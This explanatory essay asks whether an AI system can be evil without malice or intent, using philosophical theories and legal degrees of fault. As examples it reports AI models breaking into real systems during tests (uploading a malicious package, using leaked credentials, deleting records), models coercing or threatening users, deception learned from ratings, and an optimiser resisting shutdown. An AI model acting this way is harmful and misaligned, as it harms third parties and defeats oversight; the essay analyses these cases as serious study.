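# Can an AI system be evil without malice or intent?

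## What "evil", "malice" and "intent" mean

Whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could be evil is partly a question of moral philosophy and partly one for AI safety, the field that studies how to keep such systems from doing serious harm. A difficult case is a machine that kills people without hating them. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal and would turn first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Nobody in the story wants this to happen; a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goals.

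The paperclips only illustrate a type of machine, here called the indifferent optimiser, which is a capable AI that kills people because doing so serves its goal, without any ill will toward them. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) notes that making paperclips suits a thought experiment because nobody is likely to implement that goal and it has none of the emotional load of curing cancer or winning a war. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so high intelligence alone would not rule out an indifferent optimiser.

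"Evil" can describe the harm something does or the malice behind it. If an AI system killed everybody, one person might call it evil because of the deaths, while another might say it wasn't evil because it never bore anyone a grudge. They may not be disagreeing, since they may be using the word in different senses.

### Senses of "evil"

In the broad sense, anything bad is an evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) gives a toothache and a harmless lie as examples. Philosophers divide these evils into moral evils, such as murders, which result from a moral agent's intention or negligence, and natural evils, such as hurricanes, which do not.

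The deaths that the optimiser causes are evils in the broad sense, but which kind they are depends on further facts. If the machine is a moral agent, which many would deny, they may be moral evils because of what it did. If it is not, they may still be moral evils if the programmers were careless. The catastrophe would be a natural evil, like a hurricane, only if neither the machine nor any human was at fault. Even then, the label would sound odd to many people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kinds and Origins of Evil*, many people outside religious contexts are reluctant to call hurricanes, diseases and meteor strikes a source of evil at all. The idea of natural evil fits best in theology, where the puzzle is why a good and all-powerful God would permit it.

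In the narrow sense, "evil" describes only the morally worst acts, characters and events. The philosopher Marcus Singer calls evil in this sense "the worst possible term of opprobrium imaginable", and it applies only to moral agents and what they do. The dispute is about this sense, since human extinction would clearly be bad and so evil in the broad sense. Calling the optimiser evil in the narrow sense condemns it, and condemnation has to rest on something about the agent as well as the size of the harm. Philosophers disagree about what that is. John Kekes takes an evil act to imply malevolence, while Claudia Card holds that evil can come from many sorts of motive, some of them good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this ambiguity can lead a listener to hear an accusation of despicable motives that the speaker did not make. With AI, the opposite confusion can also arise,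 when someone says that a system "isn't evil", meaning only that it has no malice, and a listener concludes that it is safe.

The word "evil" can also describe different things, including acts, people and institutions. An act can be evil even if the person who did it is not, as when somebody does a terrible thing once, under heavy pressure. Some philosophers would also call a person evil who has done nothing evil, such as a sadist who enjoys other people's suffering but is too cowardly to cause any. An institution can be an organisation, such as a government or a company, or a social practice, such as slavery. Google put the motto "Don't Be Evil" in its code of conduct, and former employees later sued the company for violating it, so at least some people take the idea of an evil organisation literally. If an AI system caused a catastrophe, the company might be evil for releasing it even though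 the system itself was incapable of evil, or the system might have done one evil thing without having an evil character.

### Six degrees of fault

Most disagreement about evil in the narrow sense concerns the agent's state of mind, and criminal lawyers have already classified such states. The table lists six degrees of fault, from most to least serious, with the nearest terms in the *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute by the American Law Institute that many US states have adapted.

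| Degree of fault | How the agent stands to the harm | Nearest term in the *Model Penal Code* |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | Wants it for its own sake, or from hatred or pleasure in it | Purposely |
| Harm intended as a means | Aims at it in order to get something else | Purposely |
| Harm foreseen as a side effect | Does not aim at it, but is practically certain that it will follow | Knowingly |
| Recklessness | Goes ahead despite awareness of a serious and unjustified risk of it | Recklessly |
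| Negligence | Fails to notice a risk of it that the agent ought to have noticed | Negligently |
| No fault | Had no reason to expect it, or had a good enough reason to cause it | None |

A man who kicks a dog just for the pleasure of hurting it acts from malice. A hypothetical AI counterpart is a system that keeps people alive and in pain because it values their pain. Nobody has shown that a released model is like this. Carter Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, wrote that harmful behaviour in staged tests is not evidence that current released models are malicious. Hostile language is also weak evidence of malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recounts how an early version of a leading chatbot told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", and treats the message as an output that no one intended.

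The standard example of harm intended as a means is a hired killing. The killer may feel nothing about his victim, but he kills to earn his fee. Courts treat such intermediate steps as intended. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he had still intended to corrupt a public official. Among AI systems, the closest examples are the models that Musheno describes as using coercion to reach their goals in staged tests, since coercion works by threatening harm to get compliance. The indifferent optimiser is also an example if it kills people to stop them from switching it off.

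The machine belongs one step lower if people starve because it takes the farmland and water for its factories. It would make just as many paperclips if they survived. Ashton borrows a human parallel from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. A man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't want to kill the passengers, but he knows they are virtually certain to die if it goes off. Ashton expects algorithms to do harm this way more often than by aiming at it, because they focus single-mindedly on one outcome and notoriously lack common sense.

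In *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference* (2014), the legal scholar Kenneth Simons gives an example of recklessness: a cyclist keeps up a very high speed on a path shared with pedestrians, knowing that a collision is a real possibility. A possible example from AI comes from an assessment published in September 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It covers four incidents in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

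The model stated throughout the episode that it was in a simulation, and if it had simply believed this, it would not have been reckless. Anthropic's researchers therefore reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible real-world harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Recklessness means going ahead despite recognising the risk. The reruns suggest the model did this, but they were edited, so they are only indirect evidence about the original episode. Anthropic uses "recklessness" more loosely, for a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

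Another of the four incidents looks more like negligence, as when a driver backs out of a garage without looking and hits a child. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because its systems were reachable from the exercise network and it shared a name with the fictional target. The model almost never questioned this assumption, and it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic calls this reckless as well. But when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which suggests more that it had failed to notice the risk than that it was willing to take it.

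Now suppose that the driver backs out carefully, late at night, and crushes a drunk neighbour lying under the car. Simons uses this case to show that learning of a harm afterwards has no bearing on guilt. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes an AI agent in charge of a power grid that overloads a transmission line and burns it out, unaware that the line needed maintenance. The agent was not at fault if no record it could consult mentioned the problem, but the case rises to negligence if there was such a record and the agent failed to check it. A good enough reason can also remove fault, even when the agent clearly foresees the harm. For example, a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will badly injure the child, has done nothing wrong.

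All these AI examples describe models as if they could have aims and be aware of risks. People disagree about whether models can, in the sense that a court or a moral philosopher would require.

### Where the law draws its lines

The law does not treat malice, in the ordinary sense, as a separate mental state. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person acts purposely when it is his "conscious object" to cause a result, whether he wants the result for its own sake or for a fee. Many states still use the old phrase "malice aforethought" for the mental element of murder. According to H2O's *Malice Aforethought*, a chapter of a free online casebook, the phrase may once have meant actual ill will formed in advance, but it is now almost a placeholder for several different mental states. In the chapter's example, a woman bombs a plane to kill her husband and also kills 100 other people. She acts with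 purpose towards him and with knowledge towards the rest, and she is guilty of 101 murders.

The Code, as reprinted in H2O's *Homicide*, also counts a reckless killing as murder if it shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life". Simons explains the need for such a category with the case of a torturer who beats his victim for pleasure and plans to keep him alive so that the pleasure will last, but the victim dies. The torturer did not aim to kill and was not certain that the victim would die, so on the simple scale he was merely reckless about the death. Yet he seems at least as culpable as many people who kill on purpose. The case also shows that a degree of fault applies to a particular harm, since the torturer was malicious about the pain but reckless about the death.

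"Intent" means different things in different legal systems. In the *Model Penal Code*, "intentionally" means "purposely", so a man who bombs a plane for the insurance kills his passengers knowingly but does not intend their deaths. Ashton explains that an English jury may find that a defendant intended a death if it was virtually certain and he knew that. Moral philosophers usually use the narrower sense, in which an agent intends only what it aims at, as an end or as a means. Under the doctrine of double effect, intended harm is harder to justify than harm foreseen as a side effect. Simons finds this distinction virtually identical to the legal one between purpose and knowledge.

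The order of the six degrees is only a rough guide to blame. Simons compares a manufacturer that studies a design's dangers carefully and wrongly concludes that the benefits slightly outweigh them with one that skips safety research to get the product to market. The first knows more about the risk but is less to blame. Simons also reports an experiment in which Francis Shen and colleagues asked ordinary people to sort described cases into the Code's categories. People could tell purposeful from knowing harm, and reckless from negligent, but could not reliably tell knowing from reckless. They may not have seen why an agent's blame should depend merely on how large a risk it believes it is creating. Apart from purpose, the legal categories depend on what the agent believed or should have believed, and reveal little about what it cared about, which is the main thing for many theories of evil.

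### Misalignment, and the two questions in the title

AI researchers call a machine like the optimiser misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims, or is ready to use means, that its makers and users would reject. Some definitions are wider than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes any propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, which covers giving false information as well as resisting shutdown. Shah and colleagues require that the system knowingly cause harm against its developer's intent. They distinguish misalignment from misuse, where a human user intends the harm, and from mistakes like the one on the power grid. But they use "knowingly" broadly, to include a bias that the model has learned as a kind of instinct, and a model that training has taught to believe honestly that a harmful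 action is good. They call the misaligned system an "adversary", but their definition doesn't require hostility. Calling a system misaligned therefore leaves open how much it is at fault. An aligned system can also do harm, since one that faithfully serves a murderous owner may be perfectly aligned with him.

Whether an AI can be evil without malice and whether it can be evil without intent are two questions that can have different answers. The hired killer intends a death but bears no malice, so anyone who calls him evil accepts that evil doesn't require malice. They may still think it requires intent, and so may not call the insurance bomber evil, or an optimiser that lets people starve. A useful question for any theory of evil is therefore what minimum degree of fault it requires. If it requires malice, the indifferent optimiser isn't evil, however many people die. If it requires intended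 harm, the optimiser can be evil if it killed people to keep them from interfering, but not if it merely used up what they needed to live.

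## The view that evil requires malice, and the sceptics who would drop the word

Some philosophers think that doing evil requires ill will. On their view, a person who kills from greed or indifference may do something terrible but not evil. Their argument starts from the premise that we can learn little about whoever caused a harm from its size.

Formosa, in *A Conception of Evil*, describes Dave, who normally never drinks but gets very drunk on hearing that his closest friend has died. Driving home, he causes another car to swerve into a tree, killing the family of five inside. The next day he feels overwhelming guilt. What Dave did was very wrong, but many people would hesitate to call it evil. A murderer who hunted down the same family out of hatred would have caused the same five deaths, so if only the murderer did evil, the difference must lie in him rather than in the harm.

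Hazlett, in *Non-Moral Evil*, finds problems with other ways of defining evil. Evil cannot simply be whatever causes death and pain, because earthquakes do that. Adding that the harm must be intentional seems to condemn soldiers who fight in a just war. Defining evil as whatever horrifies us doesn't explain what about the act horrifies us. Hazlett therefore looks to the evildoer's motives and feelings, and ill will is the obvious candidate. The victim of cruelty suffers because somebody wanted it, which would explain why cruelty horrifies us in a way that a fatal accident does not, even one that kills more people. But this argument doesn't show that evil requires malice. Hazlett recognises two kinds of wickedness, an attraction to harm and an indifference to it, and nothing so far rules out the indifferent kind.

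### Hatred, pleasure and the wish to do wrong

The best-known version of the requirement comes from Kekes, in *The Roots of Evil* (2005). He thinks an action is evil if and only if it has a malevolent motive, causes serious and excessive harm, and lacks a morally acceptable excuse. Serious harm includes death, mutilation and prolonged, excruciating pain. Harm is excessive when it goes beyond what the evildoer needs for his purpose. Acceptable excuses include self-defence, unavoidable accident and blameless ignorance.

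Kekes illustrates the excess with a robber. Robbing someone at gunpoint is bad, but a robber who already has the money and then tortures, mutilates and murders his victim does evil. Wanting money explains the robbery but not the violence that follows, which Kekes explains by saying that evildoers treat their victims with "ill will, rage, or hatred".

Kekes requires malice but not always intent. He holds people responsible for some evil they did not intend, for instance when they lacked knowledge they ought to have had, and his earlier work also deals with evil that people do not choose. He could perhaps call the death in Simons's torture case evil.

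Kekes's own examples are hard to reconcile with his first component. He builds *The Roots of Evil* around six cases, and Flint's review of the book lists the motive Kekes finds in each. The crusaders who massacred the Cathars in medieval France acted from faith, and Robespierre acted from ideology during the Terror. Franz Stangl, who ran the Treblinka death camp, was motivated by ambition, and Charles Manson, who had people murdered, by envy. The officers who tortured and killed in Argentina's "dirty war" acted from a sense of honour, and John Allen, an American criminal, robbed, raped and killed to relieve his boredom. Formosa objects that someone who acts from faith, or arguably from ambition, honour or boredom, is not malevolent in any normal sense.

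Kekes could answer that these motives gave rise to hatred. That is plausible for Manson, who on Kekes's account hated successful people because he envied them, and perhaps for crusaders who hated heretics. It is much less plausible for Stangl, who mainly wanted to advance his career.

In *Calibrating Evil* (2002), the philosopher Hillel Steiner defines evil acts as wrong acts that their doers enjoy. He treats evil as the opposite of supererogation, which means doing good beyond what duty requires. Because he thinks supererogatory acts are right but painful to perform, he concludes that evil acts should be wrong but pleasant. Roy Perrett instead holds that an evil act must be "a wrongdoing which is done because it is wrong", a line quoted in Łukomska's *Moral Evil as a "Thick" Ethical Concept* (2022). The classic example is St Augustine, who confessed to once stealing some pears solely to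 do something wrong.

These tests can give different results, and strictly speaking only Kekes's is a test for malice. Suppose a man kills his neighbour out of hatred, believes the neighbour deserved it, and finds the killing sickening. He has the ill will that Kekes requires, but he neither enjoys the act nor does it because it is wrong. A teenager who shoplifts out of defiance and enjoys it may pass Steiner's and Perrett's tests without wishing harm on anybody.

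### What Singer requires

Marcus Singer's definition of an evil motive in *The Concept of Evil* (2004) is broader than malice, although he at first seems to agree with Kekes. He thinks that evil deeds must come from evil motives and that nobody does evil by accident or through thoughtlessness. He writes that a serious harm without an agent's intentions behind it is a misfortune or a calamity. He defines an evil motive as a motive or intention to do something that one knows, believes or has reason to believe is horrendously wrong, and so to cause immense suffering. A person meets this condition by deliberately hurting someone "for the sake of doing so, or without caring", so many people who hate nobody also meet it.

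Singer distinguishes six states of mind in which people do horrendous things, and he counts four of them as evil. The table adds an AI system that might fit each one.

| Why the agent does it | Singer's verdict | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that it is evil, and does it for that reason | Malignant evil | A system that torments people because tormenting them is wrong |
| Knows that it is evil, and does not care | Ruthless evil | An optimiser that knows killing people is wrong but gives this no weight |
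| Would call it evil if its own side were the victims, but not when others are | Fanatical evil | A system that condemns the destruction of AIs but not of people |
| Knows that it is evil, but has other reasons, such as convenience | Egoistic evil | A system that kills its operators to keep itself running |
| Knows that it is bad, but fairly judges that it serves a greater good | Not evil | A system that sacrifices a few people to save many, after weighing everything it could know |
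| Believes that it is good | Not evil | A system that training has left honestly convinced that killing people is right |

The indifferent optimiser looks like a case of ruthless evil, which Singer ranks second only to malignant evil. To qualify, though, the machine has to know that what it does is evil. A superintelligence could surely predict which acts people would call evil, but Singer says that understanding evil as evil requires a moral sense, which a machine built to make paperclips may lack. He also says, however, that an evildoer need not consciously apply the concept, and that having reason to believe an act horrendously wrong is enough. His account therefore tends to support the view that the optimiser is evil, provided that moral reasons can be reasons for a machine at all.

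One of Singer's examples shows how seriously he takes indifference. A man in Texas held two women captive in an apartment, where he beat and raped them. The neighbours could hear the women screaming all day, yet none called the police. Singer judges that if these neighbours were not evil, they were at least wicked. They had no malice towards the women and had not caused the harm.

### Killers who feel nothing and liars who enjoy it

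The simplest test for the pleasure theory is a serial killer who takes no pleasure in torturing and killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports critics' view that he is plainly an evildoer. In *Moral Saints, Moral Monsters, and the Mirror Thesis*, Barry asks us to imagine that Dennis Rader, a real murderer, enjoyed his crimes at first but gradually became jaded and carried on just as ruthlessly. If evil depended on pleasure, Rader would have stopped being evil once he became jaded.

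The theory also applies to people whom nobody would call evil. The philosopher Luke Russell points out that someone might enjoy telling a white lie. Barry gives the examples of stealing a candy bar and annoying a neighbour, and says that many of us sometimes enjoy doing what we know is wrong.

Hazlett suggests changing Steiner's definition to require that the doer take pleasure in the wrongness itself. This excludes most people who enjoy telling white lies, since they probably enjoy sparing someone's feelings or being clever. But it still includes the boy who steals pears for the thrill of doing wrong. It is better to require serious harm as well, as Kekes does. Even malicious acts seem to need serious harm to be evil, since, as Russell observes, people can mildly insult bus drivers out of malice without doing anything evil. But adding this requirement means giving up Steiner's idea that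 wrongness and pleasure are enough for evil.

The jaded killer is less of a problem for Kekes than for Steiner, because people can want things they no longer enjoy. If the imagined Rader still wanted his victims to suffer, he still bore them ill will. *The Thin Moral Concept of Evil* (Wilby, 2022) presents a harder case, as part of an argument taken from Russell. Somebody murders or tortures an innocent person "through gritted teeth", purely to achieve some further end. He doesn't hate the victim, takes no pleasure in the act and would rather not do it. Any theory that requires malice implies that such an act is not evil.

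A defender can accept this result. The torture is still a dreadful wrong, and the torturer can still go to prison for life, since, as Singer points out, courts punish people for crimes, not for "evil-doing". The defender can also say the theory covers only one kind of evil. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers who insist on such motives sometimes call their subject "pure" or "diabolical" evil. It is reasonable to study that kind, but a defender who limits the theory to it concedes that other kinds of evil need no malice.

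The view that the reluctant torturer does no evil is consistent, but it is hard to see why his reluctance should matter so much when he knows exactly what he is doing to his victim. Latham, Miller and Norton (2019) found that ordinary people have many different conceptions of an evil action, so common opinion will not settle the question. On balance, malice seems to be one of the things that can make a terrible wrong evil, but not a requirement for evil.

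If evil required the purest kind of malice, there might be no evil. Wilby quotes David Hume, who wrote that "absolute, unprovoked, disinterested malice" perhaps never has a place in the human heart. Barry similarly says that a Nazi picked as a model of evil probably did not want to do wrong for its own sake. Singer replies that such a will is at least possible. People often want things they judge to be bad, as smokers do, and if somebody can will the good for its own sake, somebody else could will the bad in the same way. Kekes has less need of this reply, because he counts even a short burst of blind rage as a malevolent motive, and rage is common.

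### A machine that wanted suffering

Hume's doubt is about humans, so it may not apply to machines. If Bostrom is right that a machine could have almost any final goal, that goal could be human suffering, even if no human has ever wanted suffering for its own sake. Safety researchers worry about such spiteful systems, though the optimiser is the more familiar fear.

On Kekes's theory the optimiser does no evil, because it has no ill will and does no more harm than its goal requires. This holds even if it kills everyone. Kekes does treat the quantity of harm, such as the murder of thousands of innocent people, as a possible sign of ill will, but quantity is only evidence of a motive. It is hard to explain why a human being would murder thousands without hatred or something like it, whereas we already know that the optimiser would kill people to get the land and the metal.

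The malice view ought to condemn a machine that, unlike the optimiser, kept people in pain because it valued their pain, but some versions of the view might not. On Steiner's definition, the machine would have to enjoy what it did, so a machine without feelings could never do evil, however much pain it caused. On Perrett's, it would have to hurt people because hurting them is wrong, whereas this machine might pursue pain just as the optimiser pursues paperclips. On Kekes's, the answer depends on whether ill will has to be a feeling or can be a settled aim of harming people. If an aim is enough, the machine has the motive that evil requires, though this leaves open whether it could be a moral agent.

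### The case against the word

Evil-sceptics would rather drop the word "evil" and use "bad" and "wrong" instead. Their arguments are most awkward for theories that require malice, because these theories come closest to the popular idea of the evildoer as a monster.

One argument for dropping the word "evil" is that it commits us to the supernatural. The historian Inga Clendinnen and the philosopher Phillip Cole associate it with dark forces and the Devil, and conclude that people who believe in neither should leave the word to fiction. Wilby mentions in their favour that the word became less common from the seventeenth century, much as belief in magic did. The philosophers Eve Garrard and Claudia Card reply that there is also a secular idea of evil. Garrard and McNaughton add that ordinary people use and understand the word competently, often in secular settings. This reply seems right,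 because Kekes's definition refers to motives, harms and excuses, none of which is supernatural.

Sceptics also complain that "evil" explains nothing. For Clendinnen, to call an act evil is to call it incomprehensible. Cole argues that people use the word when they lack an explanation, as when they wonder why two ten-year-old boys in England tortured and murdered the toddler James Bulger while other boys with similar genes and upbringings do little harm. In his view, people who call the killing evil are only attributing it to supernatural forces or calling it a mystery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Garrard and Russell reply that "good" and "wrong" explain no more than "evil" does, and that a word can be worth keeping for describing and judging. They also think "evil" can explain something. In Garrard's theory, evil acts come from a particular kind of motive, so calling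 an act evil helps explain why the person did it and why it horrifies us.

A malice theorist can use the same defence, since learning that somebody acted from malice rules out accident and greed. But Wilby describes a sceptical reply that if "evil" stands for a certain state of mind, that state of mind explains the act, and we could just name it. This reply works against using "evil" as an explanation, but it doesn't affect the word's use as a verdict.

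The most practical complaint about the word "evil" is that people abuse it. Cole calls talk of evil "a highly dangerous and inhumane discourse" (quoted in Łukomska) and observes that people never call something evil hesitantly. When President George W. Bush called Iraq, Iran and North Korea an "axis of evil", he probably made peaceful relations with them less likely. The label can also suggest that a person will never change. Russell remarks that a reformed criminal would more naturally call his past crimes extremely wrong than evil. Card replies that people abuse every moral word, so if abuse were reason enough to drop one, we would have to drop "right" and "wrong" too.

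Sceptics can answer that "evil" is riskier than other moral terms, because it is the harshest condemnation and people disagree about what it implies. Card and Kekes still think it more dangerous to ignore evil than to try to understand it. Singer, who is not a sceptic, shares some of the concern. He notes that opponents called Reagan, Roosevelt and even Washington evil, and he thinks that using the word so loosely damages politics.

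Friedrich Nietzsche argued that weak and powerless people invented the idea of evil, out of envy and resentment, to take revenge on their oppressors. He also thought that the idea encourages people to value relief from suffering above creative achievement. Card replies that victims who call their treatment evil often show a healthy recognition of injustice. She also suggests that people who want to drop the word may find it less daunting to question other people's motives than to prevent atrocities. Her reply is strongest where there are real victims. Even if Nietzsche was right about where the idea came from, that would not show that torture isn't evil.

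Łukomska raises a problem that applies especially to the malice view. To justify our harshest condemnation, we point to how abnormal the evildoer is. But the more abnormal he seems, the less sure we can be that he is responsible. A machine that wanted suffering for its own sake would be about as abnormal as an agent can be, so its responsibility would be especially uncertain.

### "Evil grins"

The sceptics' complaints are more convincing when people talk about "evil AI". Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, says in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that people discussing the goals of AI systems can sound as if they expect "human-like motivations and perhaps evil grins", which makes the subject seem wacky. He prefers to say that a system "aims" for something. The chess computer Deep Blue aimed for checkmate in the sense that it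 calculated where each move might lead and chose moves that fitted a plan for getting there, without desiring checkmate as a person desires food or power.

Karnofsky then imagines an AI assistant that can browse the web and spend its user's money. The user asks for a great television at a great price. Deceiving a seller or breaking into a website might help the assistant get one, and it would need no malice to do either.

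He also describes how training could teach a system to deceive. If the person rating the system's answers is mistaken about some of the questions, honest answers to those questions get bad ratings and answers that match the person's beliefs get good ones. Over many rounds, the ratings favour a system that tells people what they will accept over one that tells them the truth. It would be false to call that system evil in the sense that requires malice. The sceptics are right that "evil" can take the place of an explanation here, because the word would distract from the ratings, which are the real explanation and which engineers can investigate.

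People who call a person evil may treat him more harshly than he deserves, but when the word is applied to AI, people are more likely to dismiss a warning because it seems to be about a cartoon villain. Card's defence of the word still holds for someone who has explained what they mean by it and is judging what a system did. But people warning about an indifferent optimiser would be clearer if they said what it is optimising for and what it would do to anyone in its way.

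## The view that a missing restraint is enough

Several philosophers think that a person can be evil because he lacks a restraint that most people have. Most people who want a colleague's job, for example, never even consider killing him for it. Someone without this restraint may do evil to get something ordinary, such as money or a quiet life, and he need not hate anybody. Mary Midgley, as Formosa reports in *A Conception of Evil*, explained evildoing by the absence of the motives that should have stopped it. If she was right, the indifferent optimiser is a better candidate for evil than it was on Kekes's theory, because it has no motives to hold it back.

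The Neoplatonists of late antiquity already held that evil is only a lack of goodness, as disease is a lack of health. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Todd Calder objects that a sadistic torturer does not simply lack compassion. She also has a desire for her victim to suffer. Any theory that explains evil by what the evildoer lacks has to account for such a person.

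### Garrard on silenced reasons

Eve Garrard's theory starts from the idea that a strong reason can cancel, or "silence", a weak one instead of just outweighing it. Garrard distinguishes two kinds of silencing. A reason metaphysically silences a consideration when the reason is so weighty that the consideration objectively stops being a reason. It psychologically silences a consideration for a person when that person stops being moved by the consideration.

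An example from Peter Singer (not the Marcus Singer of the six states of mind) illustrates her account. You pass a shallow pond in clean clothes. Ordinarily, keeping your clothes clean is a good reason to stay out of the water. If a child is drowning in the pond, it is no reason at all, so the child's need has metaphysically silenced it. In a virtuous person the silencing is also psychological, and she helps the child without considering her clothes.

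Garrard's evildoer psychologically silences considerations so weighty that they metaphysically silence her reasons for acting. Someone who lets the child drown to keep his clothes clean, and is not moved at all by the child's danger, fits this definition exactly. In a passage that Łukomska quotes, Garrard writes that the victims' sufferings "count for nothing at all" in the evildoer's deliberations. John McDowell uses "silencing" for a feature of virtue, which *Virtuous Construal* describes as certain considerations failing to operate as reasons in a virtuous person's thinking. Some considerations also fail to operate as reasons in the thinking of Garrard's evildoer, but they are ones that should.

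On this view, evil differs in kind from ordinary wrongdoing, as Garrard and McNaughton still argue, and does not depend on the amount of harm. Garrard counts schoolyard bullies as evildoers, and Formosa expects her to agree with Stephen de Wijze about two further cases. De Wijze thinks that a man who kills his wife and her lover in a fit of jealousy does something very wrong but not evil, while a Nazi who forces a religious Jew to spit on the Torah does evil, though nobody dies. Formosa replies that the humiliation is itself a grave harm. Even if Garrard, like Steiner, had to add a requirement of serious harm, a machine that kills people would meet it.

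Luke Russell and Calder raise a more damaging objection. Suppose that John sees the drowning child and feels a slight urge to help, but lets the child die to keep his clothes clean. Because the urge moved him a little, the child's danger was not silent for him, and on Garrard's theory he does no evil. The reluctant torturer does no evil on this theory either, since he would rather not be torturing anyone. Łukomska remarks that silence is often only the last stage of turning down the volume, which suggests that Garrard has mistaken a difference in degree for a difference in kind.

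Garrard could accept the result and say that John's act is dreadful in some other way. But then our harshest condemnation depends on whether a man felt a twinge. The difficulty is even clearer with machines, whose priorities can be expressed as numbers. Suppose one optimiser gives a human life no weight and another values each life as highly as one paperclip. The second machine silences nothing, and it would save a drowning child if doing so didn't reduce the number of paperclips it could make. But it could make far more than one paperclip from the land and metal that keep a person alive, so it kills everybody, just as the first does. Garrard's view implies that only the first machine does evil, which is hard to believe.

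Formosa uses a sadist he calls Sade to raise a different problem. Sade hears his victims' screams and enjoys them partly because he knows he is breaking a sacred rule. Garrard has a partial answer. If the screams attract Sade and never hold him back, they are silent as reasons against torture, even though he knows other people would count them as reasons. The answer doesn't work for a sadist who feels the pull of conscience and enjoys overcoming it.

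People's lives are surely important enough to cancel any reason for making another paperclip, but the optimiser does not treat them as a reason to stop. Only one phrase in Garrard's account is hard to apply to it. She writes that the victims' sufferings play no part in the evildoer's deliberations, whereas a competent optimiser would think about human suffering a good deal, because frightened people fight back. But a murderer who gags his victim has also taken the screams into account, so Garrard must mean that suffering plays no part as a reason against the act, and the optimiser does not treat it as one either.

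### Morton's barriers

Adam Morton's barrier theory, from *On Evil* (2004), concerns an earlier stage of thought. In the definition Formosa quotes, an act is evil when it results from a "strategy or learned procedure" that lets a person choose what to do without being inhibited by the barriers that ought to have been in place against considering harming or humiliating others.

The barriers keep certain options from coming up for consideration, as with the colleague's job. A person can learn a procedure for getting past them. A new prison guard who cannot bring himself to hit anyone may learn from the others to think of beatings as discipline, and then he can consider a beating as calmly as a change of shift. This helps to explain how ordinary people come to do terrible things, which is Morton's main interest. He argues that most evil acts are the work of people "disturbingly like you and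 me". In the publisher's summary of Morton's book, the barriers "simply break down", which leaves out that the person has acquired a procedure he can use again, rather than just having something happen to him.

Morton can deal with John more easily than Garrard can. For Morton, John's twinge doesn't matter, because he should never have been weighing a child against his trousers. But Morton's theory requires an evil act to come from a strategy or something learned, so it has a gap if John has no settled way of getting past his scruples and this was a single lapse.

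Morton had put more weight on malice in *Bad versus Evil*, a talk for a seminar on genocide that he wrote before the book. He described an organiser of famine relief who drinks all night and is too hung over to guard the fuel for the planes, so people starve. He also described a businessman who keeps every contract while his invention puts millions out of work, and a believer who persuades destitute mothers to give up their children to her church. All three act wrongly, but Morton denied that their motives were evil. The simplest explanation, he said, was that they lacked malice.

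Two other cases in the talk show why malice alone could not explain evil. In one, a partly invented President Truman drops the atomic bombs although he could have ended the war with fewer deaths, and he regrets the deaths as a side effect. Morton calls this very seriously wrong, but not an enormous evil. In the other, somebody sells a food additive or infant formula knowing that it will kill millions, and Morton says this could rank high on evil. Neither of them aims at anyone's death. The barrier theory can explain the different verdicts better than malice can, because the seller has let mass killing become a business option, whereas Truman is at war and has to consider killing people whatever he decides.

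Like the seller, the optimiser compares courses of action, including lethal ones, and rules none out in advance. If it acquired this way of choosing in training, it has a learned procedure in a fairly literal sense. The clause about barriers that ought to have been in place is harder to apply. Morton means that a guard, for example, ought to have had scruples, but an engineer who says the same of a machine may mean only that someone ought to have installed barriers, which is a criticism of its builders. The optimiser meets Morton's definition only if there is some way the machine itself ought to have been.

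Real models may have barriers that work some of the time. In Anthropic's reruns of the malicious upload, Claude Mythos 5 stopped once it had unambiguous evidence that the environment was real. So it did treat the prospect of real harm as a reason to stop, and under Garrard's theory the act would not be evil even if the harm had been far greater. Under Morton's theory, the question would be whether the model should have considered the upload at all while it was still unsure whether the environment was real.

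Morton also argues that one act can be more evil than another and yet less wrong. He thinks a sadistic rape is more evil than the hungover organiser's negligence, even though the negligence kills thousands. If he is right, a machine could do something far more wrong than a sadist does and still be less evil than the sadist.

Laurence Thomas belongs with the philosophers who require malice, although he too describes a missing restraint. Normally, he writes, a person's "moral sensibilities would get in the way" of an act that does such serious harm, but an evildoer's do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also expects evildoers to delight in causing harm or to hate their victims. The optimiser meets the first condition if an agent with no moral sensibilities counts as one whose sensibilities failed to intervene, but it does not meet the second.

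### Calder and Kramer on what the evildoer wants

Calder holds that to do evil, a person must desire significant harm to someone else, or something that cannot happen without that harm, for the sake of an unworthy goal. A goal is unworthy if the world would be no better with the goal achieved and the harm done than with neither. Suppose a man poisons his aunt to inherit her house. His goal is unworthy because a world in which he has the house and she is dead is no better than one in which she lives and he keeps renting. His motive fits Calder's account even if he is fond of her or feels nothing as he poisons her.

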